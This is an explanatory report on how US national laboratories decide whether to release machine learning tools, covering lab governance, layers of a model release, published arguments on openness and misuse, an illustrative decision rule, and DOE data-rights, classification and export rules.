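# Open-source machine learning at national laboratories: when to release a capability and when to keep it

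## What national labs build and what it means to release it

A national laboratory is a research institution that a government owns or mainly funds to serve national missions. The US Department of Energy (DOE) has 17, and their work ranges from particle physics and battery chemistry to maintaining nuclear warheads. They also build machine learning tools, which are programs that learn patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

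Labs have reason to publish these tools, since public money pays for them and scientists elsewhere could often use them. But some of the same labs do secret work, and a tool that helps a university chemist may also help a foreign weapons programme, which is a reason to hold back. The Department of Energy's *Office of Laboratory Policy* lists the balance between open science and national security among the office's responsibilities. However, "release" covers several different acts, and labs often close a tool for reasons unrelated to security.

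### Who owns the labs and who runs them

The federal government owns all 17 labs but runs only one. According to Anderson's *Director's Corner*, this is the National Energy Technology Laboratory, where the staff work directly for the government. A contractor, which may be a company, a university or a partnership of both, runs each of the other 16. The Department of Energy's *DOE Corporate Overview* (2024) traces this arrangement to the Manhattan Project, when the government wanted both control over fissionable material and the expertise of universities and industry. The division of labour has changed little. According to the Department of Energy's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*, the government sets the research objectives and the controls on security, safety and spending, and the contractor handles daily operations.

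The contractor's fee is small, averaging under 3.5% of annual operating costs across DOE's contractor-run labs and under 1% at those that do mainly basic science. A contractor therefore has less reason than a software company to keep code proprietary for income, though it has some, since labs do license proprietary programs.

*Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Gallo, 2026), an overview for Congress, counts the 16 labs among 41 contractor-run centres that federal agencies sponsor. These centres differ from ordinary contractors in two ways. They have long relationships with their sponsoring agencies; Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has worked under the same contract since 1964. They also have special access to government and supplier data, including sensitive and proprietary data. This access matters for machine learning because a model trained on restricted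 data can still contain traces of that data when it is released.

Ten of the 17 labs, including Argonne, Brookhaven, Lawrence Berkeley and Oak Ridge, belong to DOE's Office of Science. These open-science labs publish most of what they find and operate large instruments and supercomputers for visiting researchers. More than 32,000 outside researchers use such facilities across the DOE system each year.

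Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia answer instead to the National Nuclear Security Administration, a semi-autonomous agency inside DOE. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise*, Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear part of each warhead, while Sandia designs the non-nuclear parts that arm, fuze and fire it, and integrates the whole weapon with the missile or aircraft that delivers it. The three labs have about 35,600 permanent employees between them. The United States has held no explosive nuclear test since 1992, so confidence in ageing warheads has to come from smaller experiments and computer simulation. This makes software unusually important at these labs, where codes that predict how a warhead will behave partly replace test explosions.

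The remaining four labs (Idaho, Savannah River, the National Laboratory of the Rockies and the National Energy Technology Laboratory) work mostly on energy technology and nuclear clean-up.

Each tool has to be considered individually, because the kind of lab that built it doesn't settle how to treat it. By Gallo's figures, the three weapons labs spent $10.7 billion of the $21.3 billion in federally funded research at DOE's contractor-run labs in fiscal year 2024, about half, and a good part of what they do is ordinary science. The National Academies put work for other DOE offices, chiefly the Office of Science, at about 8% of the weapons labs' budgets in fiscal 2014. That figure is old but probably still a fair indication that the overlap is real. The overlap also runs the other way, since DOE's labs as a group serve the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies.

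### The layers of a machine learning project

The labs build several types of model. Two common ones are foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks, and surrogate models, which quickly approximate slow physics simulations. The Department of Energy's *DOE is Advancing the AI Innovation Ecosystem* describes a foundation model that uses the labs' technical reports to answer questions about Puerto Rico's move to renewable power, and others that Los Alamos is developing to study viral proteins. The department's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) sets out its current programme, which joins the labs with companies and universities to build more of these models.

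In a hypothetical but ordinary project, a lab has a simulation code that takes days on a supercomputer to predict how a metal deforms under a violent shock, and it trains a surrogate model that gives nearly the same answer in a second. The project has at least seven layers, and the lab could release any of them without the others.

| Layer | What an outsider gains | What the lab can still do afterwards |
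|---|---|---|
| Idea or algorithm | A direction to work in, and the knowledge that it pays off. The outsider still has to write code and find data. | Nothing. Nobody can unlearn it. |
| Paper | The reasoning and the main design choices, often with too little detail to rebuild the model. | Take down its own copy. Readers keep theirs. |
| Source code | The means to train or run a model of this type, provided the libraries that the code calls are available too. | Stop publishing updates, so that old copies age. |
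| Training data | Here, thousands of expensive simulation runs, which also serve for models the lab never thought of. | Keep new data back. |
| Weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | The working capability without the cost of training, and a starting point for adapting it. | Keep later versions back. It cannot watch or switch off the copies. |
| Evaluation results | Knowledge of where the model is accurate and where it fails, and a target to beat. | Keep later results back. |
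| Staff know-how | Judgement about which runs to trust and what to try when training goes wrong. It passes slowly, mostly between people who work together. | Stop the collaboration. What a person has learned stays learned. |

Los Alamos unintentionally tested the right-hand column in 2002, when it withdrew thousands of unclassified technical reports after the September 11 attacks. The reports had been online since 1997. Secrecy News' *Lost and Found* (2004) recounts that two independent researchers, Gregory Walker and Carey Sublette, had by then copied nearly ten gigabytes of the material. They saved almost all of it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' index, *Los Alamos Technical Reports and Publications*. The same thing can happen to any file that somebody wanted. A dataset that nobody downloaded in its first year may in practice disappear when the lab deletes it, though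 no lab should plan on that.

What an outsider can do with a model depends on which parts of the project are released. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) sorts 17 components of a model project into three classes. Class III, the least complete, contains the architecture, the final weights and light documentation such as evaluation results. Outsiders can use, modify and pass on a Class III model, but they can't reproduce it or check all of its makers' claims. Class II adds the code for training, testing and running the model, which lets outsiders test the claims and fix bugs. Class I adds the training data, the code that prepared it and snapshots of the weights from partway through training. Outsiders need a Class I release to repeat the work from start to finish.

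This ordering is awkward for a national lab. The scientific argument for openness rests largely on reproducibility, which requires a Class I release. But a Class III release already provides the usable capability and, presumably, most of the potential for misuse. If a lab publishes only the weights of the metal surrogate, others can get fast answers from it but don't have what they need to check them.

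A released file is also of little use to someone who cannot run it. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish release, which makes a component available, from access, which also requires hardware, skill and documentation. They estimate that running DeepSeek v3, one of the strongest open language models in early 2025, took at least $256,000 worth of processors. They also point out that code is largely unrunnable if it relies on libraries that only one organisation has, so a lab can publish a program and give away very little capability. Neither barrier does much to protect a scientific surrogate, because such models are often small and a government that wants one can afford the hardware.

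Know-how is the hardest layer for labs to hand over, even when they want to. Gallo describes the long contracts as a way to attract and keep expert staff, which is some evidence that sponsors think much of the value lies in the staff's expertise. In a 2016 interview, FedScoop's *How one national lab is opening up code without compromising national security*, the Livermore computer engineer Ian Lee said that some codes had been in use for 10, 20 or 30 years, and that the lab used to have trouble keeping a project alive once its developer moved on. Outsiders who have only the files would probably find it even harder to take over a program than the developer's colleagues did.

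### Degrees of access

For each layer, the lab also chooses who gets it and on what terms. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *About the LLNL Software Catalog* mentions software for internal use only, software the lab licenses to outside partners, and software it develops in public. Machine learning adds two more arrangements, the hosted service and the open-weight model. From tightest to loosest, the arrangements are:

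When a lab uses a model only internally, the model stays on the lab's own machines, and the remaining risks are theft, leaks and departing staff. The lab can also license the model to named partners under a contract that sets out what they may do. Each partner then holds a copy, so the lab depends on its partners' security as well as its own.

With a hosted service, the model stays with the lab, and users send it questions and get answers. The lab can see what people ask, block some uses and shut the service down, so this is the only form of public access that a lab can really withdraw. But developers routinely train a smaller model to imitate a larger one from its outputs, a technique called distillation, and a user who collected enough answers from the metal surrogate could build a rough copy of it.

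An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the data and training code are public. Once someone downloads the weights, the developer no longer controls that copy. Full open source involves releasing more than the weights. For ordinary software, the term has a settled meaning, which is source code under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it without paying royalties. Its meaning for models is still in some dispute. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) reports that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, based its proposed definition of open source AI on 11 components, each with licence requirements. Most open-source licences are about code, so they don't fit neatly with weights, which are data.

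Software can have an open licence and still be hard to get. The Department of Energy (DOE) runs DOE CODE, a public catalogue of software from the research it funds, and its *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (2025) names the catalogue as a channel for sharing AI code. The DOE Office of Scientific and Technical Information's *DOE CODE Instructions* include a category for open-source programs that have no public repository yet, so anyone who wants the code has to write to the developers. Conversely, a hosted model with a simple web page may reach far more people than open weights that only a specialist can run. A lab gives up steadily more control as it moves from internal use to full open source, but access doesn't always widen at the same time.

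### Why a lab closes something

The DOE CODE instructions define closed source as proprietary software that authorised users receive under restrictions, and include anything of limited availability in the category. A lab that submits closed code must also choose from a list of access limitations, which shows more about why labs keep code closed than the category does.

Some of the entries concern money rather than danger. Software is proprietary when its owner keeps or licenses it for exclusive use or income. The list has one label for inventions with a patent pending and another for trade secrets in data that a company developed at its own expense.

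Security restrictions are a separate matter and have two levels. Controlled software is unclassified, but law or policy bars its unrestricted release. The list has one label for technical data under export control (the rules on sending technology abroad or sharing it with foreign nationals) and another for information about weak points in critical infrastructure such as the power grid. Classified software is secret by law, and only cleared people who need it may see it. It does not appear on the list, which has only unclassified entries. Security and money still overlap a little, because the infrastructure label covers harm to the nation's long-term economic prosperity as well as to public safety.

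A partner's rights can also delay a release. When a lab and a company work under a cooperative research and development agreement, either side can mark results as protected, normally for up to five years after they are produced, so a lab that is willing to publish may still have to wait.

Unfinished work may well be among the most common reasons a lab hasn't released a program. The DOE Office of Scientific and Technical Information's *Scientific and Technical Software* asks labs to announce a program once a stable, usable and documented version exists and has passed the checks for sensitivity and export control. Before then, silence is normal and doesn't imply that the lab is keeping the program secret.

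These motives are worth keeping separate because they stop applying at different times. A partner's protection ends on a set date, and unfinished code gets finished, but a security restriction may have no natural end. If a lab cites security when its real reason is income or embarrassment, the restriction will be hard to review later because nobody can say what would have to change before the lab could lift it.

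### Two senses of "foundational"

People who favor releasing a tool and people who favor keeping it both often call it foundational, meaning that much other work depends on it. That work may be the whole field's or the lab's own. A foundational tool need not be a "foundation model", a technical term that refers to how a model is trained.

Sharing a tool does more good when the field builds on it. Each group that adopts the tool avoids having to write its own, and some send back corrections. *The Model Openness Framework* cites estimates that open-source software is present in 96% of the world's code bases, which suggests how widely a shared tool can spread. Lee told FedScoop that the greatest benefits were collaboration and the communities that form around a project, citing the lab's work on an open-source scheduler, a program that divides a supercomputer's time among its users.

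A lab loses more by sharing a tool if its advantage in its mission depends on that tool. Merely needing a tool is a poor reason to keep it closed. Livermore uses open-source software to build and run the computer clusters on which it simulates the nuclear stockpile, so its most sensitive mission depends on code that anyone can download. The lab needs the software to work, but does not need to keep it from other countries. Dependence may even be a reason to release a tool, since outside users find faults that the lab would otherwise have to find itself.

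The hard cases are tools that the field would build on and that also put the lab ahead of a rival. The metal surrogate could easily be one. Car-safety engineers and planetary scientists need to know how metal behaves under shock, and a fast, accurate model would save them years, but a weapons designer in another country needs the same model. Sometimes the lab can release only some of the layers, publishing the training method and the code while keeping the weights and the simulation runs that only a weapons lab could have produced. This works if the advantage comes from the data, but if it comes from the idea, the lab can't safely publish any layer, because the paper alone would give the advantage away.

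## Theories of when to share and when to withhold

A lab that owns something like the metal surrogate has to predict what other people would do with it. Philosophers, legal scholars and AI researchers have developed general arguments about this, mostly with companies and universities in mind. These arguments address how sharing affects the pace of research and whoever is ahead, and whether it helps attackers or defenders more.

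### What sharing does to a lead

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) asked whether the world benefits when AI developers promptly publish their code, algorithms and ideas. He thinks it does in the near term. One person's use of a program doesn't leave less of it for others, so giving programs away spreads existing techniques at almost no cost. He expects the effect to be small because so much is already public.

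Over a longer period, a rule that forced everyone to be open might slow research, because a company that can't profit from new ideas may stop looking for them. The case for openness is stronger when a single developer chooses it, since other developers keep their right to profit. Bostrom tentatively thinks that a funder without a profit motive speeds progress more through open science, at least in theory and methods. He is less sure about products that compete directly with commercial ones, and he cites an economic model in which free innovation crowds out so much commercial research that growth falls. His argument for open science applies fairly well to a national lab, since public money pays for the research and the contractor earns only a small fee.

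Bostrom's main worry is the race to build AI that surpasses humans. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, and the race becomes closer. The leader can't stop for six months to finish its safety work, or accept a safer system that runs more slowly, without losing the lead. A lead is also useful to a weapons lab with a metal surrogate, though the surrogate is nothing like that kind of AI, because it gives the lab time to prepare before a rival has the same tool. Bostrom's reasoning also implies that a lab with very large computers and rare data gives up less than other labs when it shares an algorithm, because outsiders still lack the other inputs.

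His view depends on what the developer shares. He thinks openness about safety techniques is clearly good, provided that little else leaks out with them. Openness about capabilities helps other people plan but may also intensify the race. He thinks open-sourcing the code for autonomous weapons would be undesirable, and says he has heard nobody call for it.

Bostrom suggests that a project could start open and close later, because ideas published long before they become dangerous would probably have spread by then even if the lab had kept them secret. But he notes that nobody can rely on openness that the developer may withdraw. University groups that build their research on a lab's tool have good reason to ask whether the next version will be public.

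### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask the narrower question of whether publishing a piece of research prevents more misuse than it causes. They wrote after OpenAI announced in February 2019 that it would hold back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2, for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Many critics of the decision borrowed arguments from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw in a program usually warn its maker and then publish. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model to show that withholding it was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, objected that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing.

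Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that the comparison holds. To estimate how much a publication helps attackers, they ask whether the attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from each other, and whether they could use it. Publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. They ask the same questions about defenders, and also how many people would work on a fix, whether a good fix exists, and how much effort it takes to distribute. The table compares their account of software flaws with the hypothetical metal surrogate.

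| Question | A flaw in a program | The metal surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Often. New flaws turn up constantly, and finding one is easier than making a scientific discovery. | An established nuclear power probably has its own codes and data. A newer weapons programme probably doesn't. |
| Could they use it? | Some flaws need very little skill once someone has written the attack code. | Only if they already have weapons designers and materials. |
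| Does publication lead to a fix? | Usually. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and it removes the flaw completely. | No. Nobody can patch the way metal behaves under shock. |
| How does the fix spread? | Through automatic updates, or one change to a website. | There is no fix to spread. |

Security considerations alone weigh against releasing the surrogate, because the newer weapons programme is squarely in the Goldilocks zone and defenders gain almost nothing. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of uranium enrichment research in the 1960s, where the blueprint for a centrifuge helps a country make a bomb but doesn't help its neighbour build a better bunker. Any case for releasing the surrogate would have to rest on its civilian uses. The framework leaves out such benefits, which is why Shevlane and Dafoe call it one input to a decision about publishing.

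Shevlane and Dafoe think that much AI misuse resembles the centrifuge more than the software flaw, because it exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no update can remove. Software that detects artificial speech helps only partly, since attackers can train their systems to evade it, and screening every call would require surveillance and produce false alarms. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases.

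Their evidence is a set of examples, mostly about fake text and speech, so the conclusion applies to a scientific model only if its misuse is equally hard to defend against. A lab's model for finding faults in power-grid software would be much closer to ordinary computer security, where openness has usually worked well. That may be changing. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) describes how a single AI model can help software makers find and patch flaws while also helping attackers find and exploit them, which undermines the timetables security researchers have relied on for disclosing flaws.

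The Goldilocks zone also differs for ideas, code and weights. A new idea helps highly capable groups that had nearly reached it themselves. Code matters more to weaker groups, since a strong group can rewrite it from the paper, and weights matter most to groups that can't afford the training. A lab worried about a rival state should therefore review most carefully the ideas in the paper and any data the rival couldn't produce. If the concern is small groups, the code and weights need the closest review.

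Labs often defend a release by arguing that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this argument because every lab can use it, and then all of them publish. They suggest asking which decision one would want the whole field to adopt. A single university can do little to put the answer into practice across the field, but DOE can partly do so by setting one policy for 17 labs. DOE can't bind foreign institutes, though, and withholding a capability will achieve little if one of them is about to publish it.

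### The case for inviting attack

Another reason for a defence organisation to publish its algorithms is that friendly outsiders may find the weaknesses before an enemy does. *Embrace Open-Source Military Research to Win the AI Competition* (Léveillé, 2019) made this case to a US commission on AI and national security, after Léveillé had spent nearly a decade working on defence research programmes. The argument depends on what Léveillé calls the "AI competition hypothesis", that the best performers on a task end up with similar scores. In 2017, 29 of the 38 entries in a well-known contest to classify objects in images were more than 95% accurate. In another contest, to fool an image classifier, the top five of 91 entries scored between 75% and 78%.

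If the hypothesis is true, a rival that copies a Pentagon algorithm gains little beyond what is already public. A rival that secretly develops an attack on the algorithm will also do little better than the open community would, so public mock attacks give a fair preview of real ones. Léveillé would mainly hide how the military intends to use a technology and hold back some of the data for testing. A rival with the algorithm and the data would still have to make them work on its own equipment, which is often the harder job.

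The main objection comes from the legal scholar Peter Swire's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004). Swire starts from two slogans that can't both be generally true: the computer experts' "there is no security through obscurity" and the wartime posters' "loose lips sink ships". He explains that secrecy works best against a first attack, and much less well if attackers can probe a defence easily and repeatedly, learning from each attempt. Encryption and mass-market software face that kind of probing, but a military base usually doesn't. The armed forces also know who their defenders are and can order them to adopt a fix, so they have less need to tell the public about a problem. Swire concludes that in a military setting disclosure tends to help attackers and not defenders.

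Each argument seems right for a different kind of tool. An image classifier on a drone that flies near enemy forces for months will face repeated probing, so secrecy protects it poorly and mock attacks should make it stronger. A model that predicts warhead behaviour on a classified network is not exposed to attackers, and releasing it would mostly show outsiders what it can do. The competition hypothesis is also weakest for this kind of model, because Léveillé's scores come from contests in which dozens of teams worked on the same public data, whereas very few organisations have data on metals under weapon conditions. Léveillé admits that military and public interests overlap only partly and replies that algorithms increasingly transfer from one problem to another, but a transferred algorithm still needs data for the new problem. Léveillé also proposes testing the hypothesis by tracking scores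 on established benchmarks, and a lab could do this for its own field before relying on the argument.

### What people disagree about

The Montréal Declaration, a 2018 statement of principles for responsible AI, calls for AI research to remain open to all, but also for restricted access when misuse is likely and would endanger the public. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) uses this conflict to ask why reasonable people disagree about release. A few people value openness for its own sake, but Whittlestone and Ovadya suspect that most disagreements come from different beliefs about how large the risks are, whether withholding works, and whether much more dangerous systems are coming soon.

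Some accounts of risk include the danger that secrecy leaves a few wealthy groups and nations in control of the technology. Sceptics of withholding expect another group to build the same thing, while others think that even a short delay gives defenders useful time. A lab that expects future systems to need a careful release process has reason to set one up now, even if today's tools hardly need it.

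Whittlestone and Ovadya also argue that prudence means having a process for weighing risks against benefits and managing any restrictions that follow, not just publishing less. Such a process makes it harder for labs to cite misuse as an excuse for keeping their advances to themselves. However, their paper doesn't show how to do the weighing, and a lab eventually has to compare some quantities.

### A simple decision rule

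The rule below is an illustration with invented numbers, and no lab is known to use it. It needs four quantities, all in the same unit, except for T, which is in years:

- g is the yearly gain from withholding, meaning the advantage the lab keeps and the misuse it delays.
- c is the yearly cost of withholding, meaning lost users, fixes, collaborators and recruits.
- T is the exclusivity period, the time before others obtain the capability by their own work, a leak or purchase.
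- K is the one-off cost of withholding, such as setting up controls and losing the chance to set a standard.

Each year of exclusivity is worth g − c to the lab, and the exclusivity lasts T years. The lab should therefore withhold if

(g − c) × T > K.

Suppose g = 3, c = 2 and K = 1.5. If others will catch up in one year, the lab gains 1 and loses 1.5 by withholding, so it should release. If they need three years, it gains 3 and loses 1.5, so it should withhold. The two options break even at a year and a half. The right choice for the same tool therefore depends on how fast others are moving, which a lab can at least partly measure. If c is greater than g, no period of exclusivity is long enough to justify withholding.

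So far g has been a known number. In practice it is the hardest of the four to estimate, because it includes misuse that hasn't happened and may never happen. The next table shows (g − c) × T when the true value of g is 20% below or above the lab's estimate of 3.

| True value of g | T = 1 year | T = 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 0.4, release | 1.2, release |
| 3.0 | 1.0, release | 3.0, withhold |
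| 3.6 | 1.6, withhold | 4.8, withhold |

An error of 20% is enough to flip either answer. The rule is this sensitive because it uses the gap between g and c, which is small compared with both. When g falls from 3 to 2.4, the gap falls from 1 to 0.4, so a 20% error in g becomes a 60% error in the gap. A lab whose g and c are close shouldn't put much faith in its answer, but it can have more confidence if one is several times the other. Economic studies of secrecy offer some help in estimating c.

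Splitting g into its parts also helps. *Swire on Disclosure, Redux* quotes an abstract by Swire that treats the effects of disclosure on security and on the organisation's competitive position as two largely independent assessments.

Withholding also delays different people by different amounts, which a single T cannot represent. Commey (2026) models this in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* by giving each group a constant yearly rate λ of obtaining a good enough substitute. A group's average wait is then 1/λ years, and the chance that it still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Release adds capability only for those who would otherwise still be without it.

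Suppose a rival state would need two years on average to match the metal surrogate (λ = 0.5) and car-safety engineers would need ten (λ = 0.1). After three years, the rival has a 22% chance of still lacking a substitute, and the engineers have a 74% chance. By then, withholding the model mostly deprives the engineers. Release can also favor attackers. In one of Commey's examples, attackers need five years on average and defenders eight months, so release adds about 3.7 times as much capability for attackers as for defenders, measured after one year. These comparisons don't settle whether to release a model, because a small gain for a dangerous user may outweigh a large gain for harmless ones.

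The rule also offers only two choices, whereas Commey compares four policies: controlled access, a head start for selected defenders followed by release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. Each policy was best under some of the 2,048 combinations of assumed inputs, and controlled access was best in 18.3% of them. When Commey narrowed or widened the assumed ranges, that share varied from 7.7% to 32.3%. These percentages show how much a general conclusion about openness depends on its assumptions. They aren't probabilities, because the inputs are invented.

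A long head start can also fail. If defenders need two years on average to put protection in place and attackers need three months to find a substitute, defenders with a one-year head start will finish first only about 11% of the time. A lab that shares a tool with trusted partners first should therefore ask how quickly they will use it.

Finally, a lab that applies the rule to one tool at a time can miss what several tools do together. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, call this the composition problem, where two pieces of research that seem innocent can combine into something dangerous. They also describe a slow drip of advances that are each too small to justify a restriction but together would justify one. Both could happen when 17 labs publish separately. As a remedy, Shevlane and Dafoe propose judging the family of methods that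 a paper is likely to lead to.

### Irreversibility and the value of waiting

A lab can release a withheld tool later, but it can't recall a released one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) adds that the lab also can't make sure every copy receives safety updates. The rule above misses this asymmetry because it treats the decision as final either way. Bostrom points out in a note that if moving from closed to open is easier than the reverse, a project that starts open gives up a valuable option.

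Environmental economists worked out what the option to wait is worth. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural site irreversibly when better information might arrive later. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) restates their result that someone who decides on today's best guess, ignoring the chance of learning more, understates the advantage of waiting. The correction, called quasi-option value, requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn, according to the OECD.

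Suppose, with the same invented values of c = 2, K = 1.5 and T = 3, that g is equally likely to be 0 or 4. Its average is 2, so (g − c) × T averages 0 and the lab should release immediately. But if a one-year study would reveal the true value of g, the lab does better to wait. It withholds during the study, incurs K, and apart from K breaks even on average for the year. If g turns out to be 0, it then releases. If g is 4, it withholds for the remaining two years and gains 2 in each. This half chance of gaining 4 is worth 2 on average, so after subtracting K the lab is ahead by 0.5, even though the average value of g hasn't changed.

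The advantage disappears if the study is slow. A two-year study leaves only one year to use the answer, so the information is worth 1 on average, which doesn't cover K, and the lab should release at once. After a three-year study, the exclusivity has run out and the answer is worth nothing. Waiting is justified when the lab expects to learn something that could change its decision while it still has exclusivity to protect.

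Some harms are serious enough that a lab would want to count them separately. Commey includes a one-off term for losses that persist because nobody can recall the copies. In the simple rule, this term would be added to (g − c) × T on the left-hand side, making withholding more attractive. The lab should count only harm that wouldn't happen anyway once others caught up. If a newer weapons programme would have an equivalent model in three years without the release, releasing the model brings the harm forward, and g already covers that.

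These arguments do not justify waiting forever. Arrow and Fisher held that an irreversible step may still be right, since irreversibility only lowers its benefits, which must then be weighed against its costs. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which urges caution, similarly argues that because weight releases are permanent, decisions about them should rest on cost-benefit analysis rather than a prior commitment to publish. The same reasoning counts against a prior commitment to secrecy.

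Waiting is also less useful when the lab can learn only by releasing. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast, where finding out whether a site holds enough oil requires drilling exploratory wells. A lab can study misuse before release, for instance by testing whether a model adds any risk beyond existing tools, but it can't learn how many people would use the tool or which faults they would discover. Publishing the code with a small demonstration model might be enough to find out, and the lab could decide later whether to release the full weights and the simulation data.

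Withholding also has permanent effects. If another group's tool becomes the standard while the lab waits, a later release won't win users back. A researcher who left to publish elsewhere may not return. The lab can still release the file later, but by then it may be worth much less.

So a lab that waits should decide in advance what will end the wait. Ovadya and Whittlestone suggest reassessing the risk at fixed intervals, every two months for example, or releasing after a particular event, such as another group replicating the work. Replication is a natural trigger under the rule, because once an equivalent tool is freely available, withholding no longer gains g but still loses c every year.

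## The rules a lab must follow and how a release is reviewed

A DOE lab needs permission to publish a tool because the government owns most of what the lab makes. Some rules cover copyright, royalties and the funder's wishes, while others cover security and can stop a release altogether. These rules determine whether a lab may publish a tool, but they give much less help in deciding whether publishing it is a good idea.

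### Two ways to release a program

DOE's contracts with the companies and universities that run its labs include a standard clause on data rights, 970.5227-2. Under the December 2024 text, *Rights in data-technology transfer* (2024), the government owns all the software and technical data that a contractor first produces under the contract. The contractor may use this material, except uranium enrichment technology, for its own purposes, but it must follow one of two procedures to claim copyright in a program. It needs the copyright to license the program, because a software licence, free or paid, is permission from the copyright holder.

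A contractor that wants to charge royalties for a program has to apply to Patent Counsel, the government lawyer who handles intellectual property for the contract. The application describes the program, names the part of DOE that funded it, and includes a plan to commercialise it within five years. It also states whether the program is under export control and, if so, which rules apply. Patent Counsel tries to answer within 60 days.

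DOE refuses permission for some categories of data, and only DOE decides what belongs in them. They include data whose release would harm national security, US industrial competitiveness or a DOE programme, or would stop DOE from meeting its treaty obligations. Export control alone isn't always grounds for refusal. With advance written approval, a contractor can license some export-controlled programs to customers who may lawfully receive them.

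The contractor keeps its exclusive position only while it is commercialising the program. During that time, the government can use the program freely but can't distribute copies to the public. Once the contractor stops, the government may publish the program. If the contractor never seriously tries to find customers, DOE can also require it to license the program to someone else.

Open-source release is easier. The contractor notifies each DOE programme that paid for a substantial part of the work, and if a programme neither agrees nor objects within two weeks, the contractor may claim copyright and release the work. The contractor need not notify a programme that has already given blanket approval. If a programme objects, the contractor consults Patent Counsel, who can still approve the release.

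Silence does not count as approval from some parties. If a company helped develop the software under a research agreement, the contractor needs the company's authorisation unless the agreement already provides for release. Other federal agencies that contributed money must also authorise the release, although Patent Counsel can approve it instead if reaching those agencies is impractical.

The contractor then announces the program to DOE's Office of Scientific and Technical Information, with a permanent link to the code. The contractor can pick a standard open-source licence or write its own, as long as the licence disclaims liability and lets users pass on modified versions. If the contractor later stops offering the program, it must send the office the latest source code and direct enquiries there. The program should therefore remain available after the lab removes it from its website,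 even if no outsider kept a copy.

The open-source procedure has no list of refused categories, and it waives the terms that otherwise give preference to American industry. Going by the clause's text alone, a contractor could release a program for free to every company in the world unless the funding programme objected, even if DOE wouldn't let the contractor license it for royalties because of the harm to US competitiveness. This makes some sense for trade, because a paid licence might give a foreign company something that its American competitors lack, whereas an open release gives all of them the same thing. But a foreign weapons programme gains as much from a free copy as from a paid one, so other rules have to deal with security.

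Government-wide policy has also encouraged release. Lee, in *Releasing Open Source Software at the Lab*, cites the Federal Source Code Policy of 2016, which required agencies to share their custom code with one another and to make at least 20% of it open source. The White House budget office set the 20% target as a three-year pilot, due to end in 2019 unless the office extended it, so a lab can't assume the target still applies. The SHARE IT Act, which became law in December 2024, requires agencies to share custom code with one another, with exceptions such as classified code, but doesn't require them to publish it.

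The federal quota would hardly have constrained Livermore. Over half of the software the lab produces is open source, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Picking an Open Source License at LLNL*, which gives collaboration, publicity and recruitment as reasons. These benefits to the lab probably explain more of its behaviour than any federal target does.

### Where weights fit

The two-week procedure covers computer software, which the clause defines as programs and the source code, algorithms, formulae and related material that would let someone produce them. The definition excludes databases, meaning collections of data for a computer to store, process and operate on, and doesn't mention model weights.

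A lawyer could argue either that a neural network's weights are software or that they are technical data. The network can't work without them, which suggests that they are part of the program. But they are also a long list of numbers that a program reads in, which sounds more like a database, and the clause counts technical data in database form as technical data, not software.

The government owns the weights whether they count as software or technical data, so the uncertainty is about procedure. If the weights of the metal surrogate are software, the lab can publish them with the code after two weeks' notice. If they are technical data, that procedure doesn't cover them. The contractor could apply to Patent Counsel, but the application requires a commercialisation plan, which makes little sense for a model the lab wants to give away. Or it could treat the weights as part of a scientific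 work, since contractors may claim copyright in articles and similar works without approval, and the clause allows for such works to appear in repositories. That seems a stretch for a file of numbers. Labs do publish weights, so their lawyers evidently find some workable reading of the clause, but there is no guarantee that all 17 labs will read it the same way.

The gap could also lead a reviewer who thinks of a release as "code" to read the source files closely and hardly consider the weights.

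### What security law forbids

Permission to claim copyright doesn't override security law. The strictest limit at a nuclear lab applies to Restricted Data, a category defined in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. It covers information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of that material to produce energy. Such information is classified from the moment it exists, unless the government has declassified it. Other national security information becomes classified only when an official decides to classify it.

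This difference creates a problem for machine learning because a model can generate a prediction about a weapon, and on the usual reading of the Act that prediction would be Restricted Data immediately, even if no official had seen it. Before clearing a model, a lab therefore has to consider both whether every file in the training set is unclassified and what the model could produce.

Companies that work with the labs face a milder version of the same problem. The Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026), which are templates for partners in its Genesis Mission, are for unclassified research. But a partner that generates information about producing or using special nuclear material must send it to the Department of Energy (DOE) for a classification review and restrict access to it for up to 90 days after DOE receives it. If DOE doesn't reply in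 that time, the restriction ends.

Export controls apply to much more of the labs' unclassified work, mainly through three sets of rules. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover items with both civilian and military uses. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover military items and related technical data. DOE's own rules cover nuclear technology. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national counts as an export even inside the United States.

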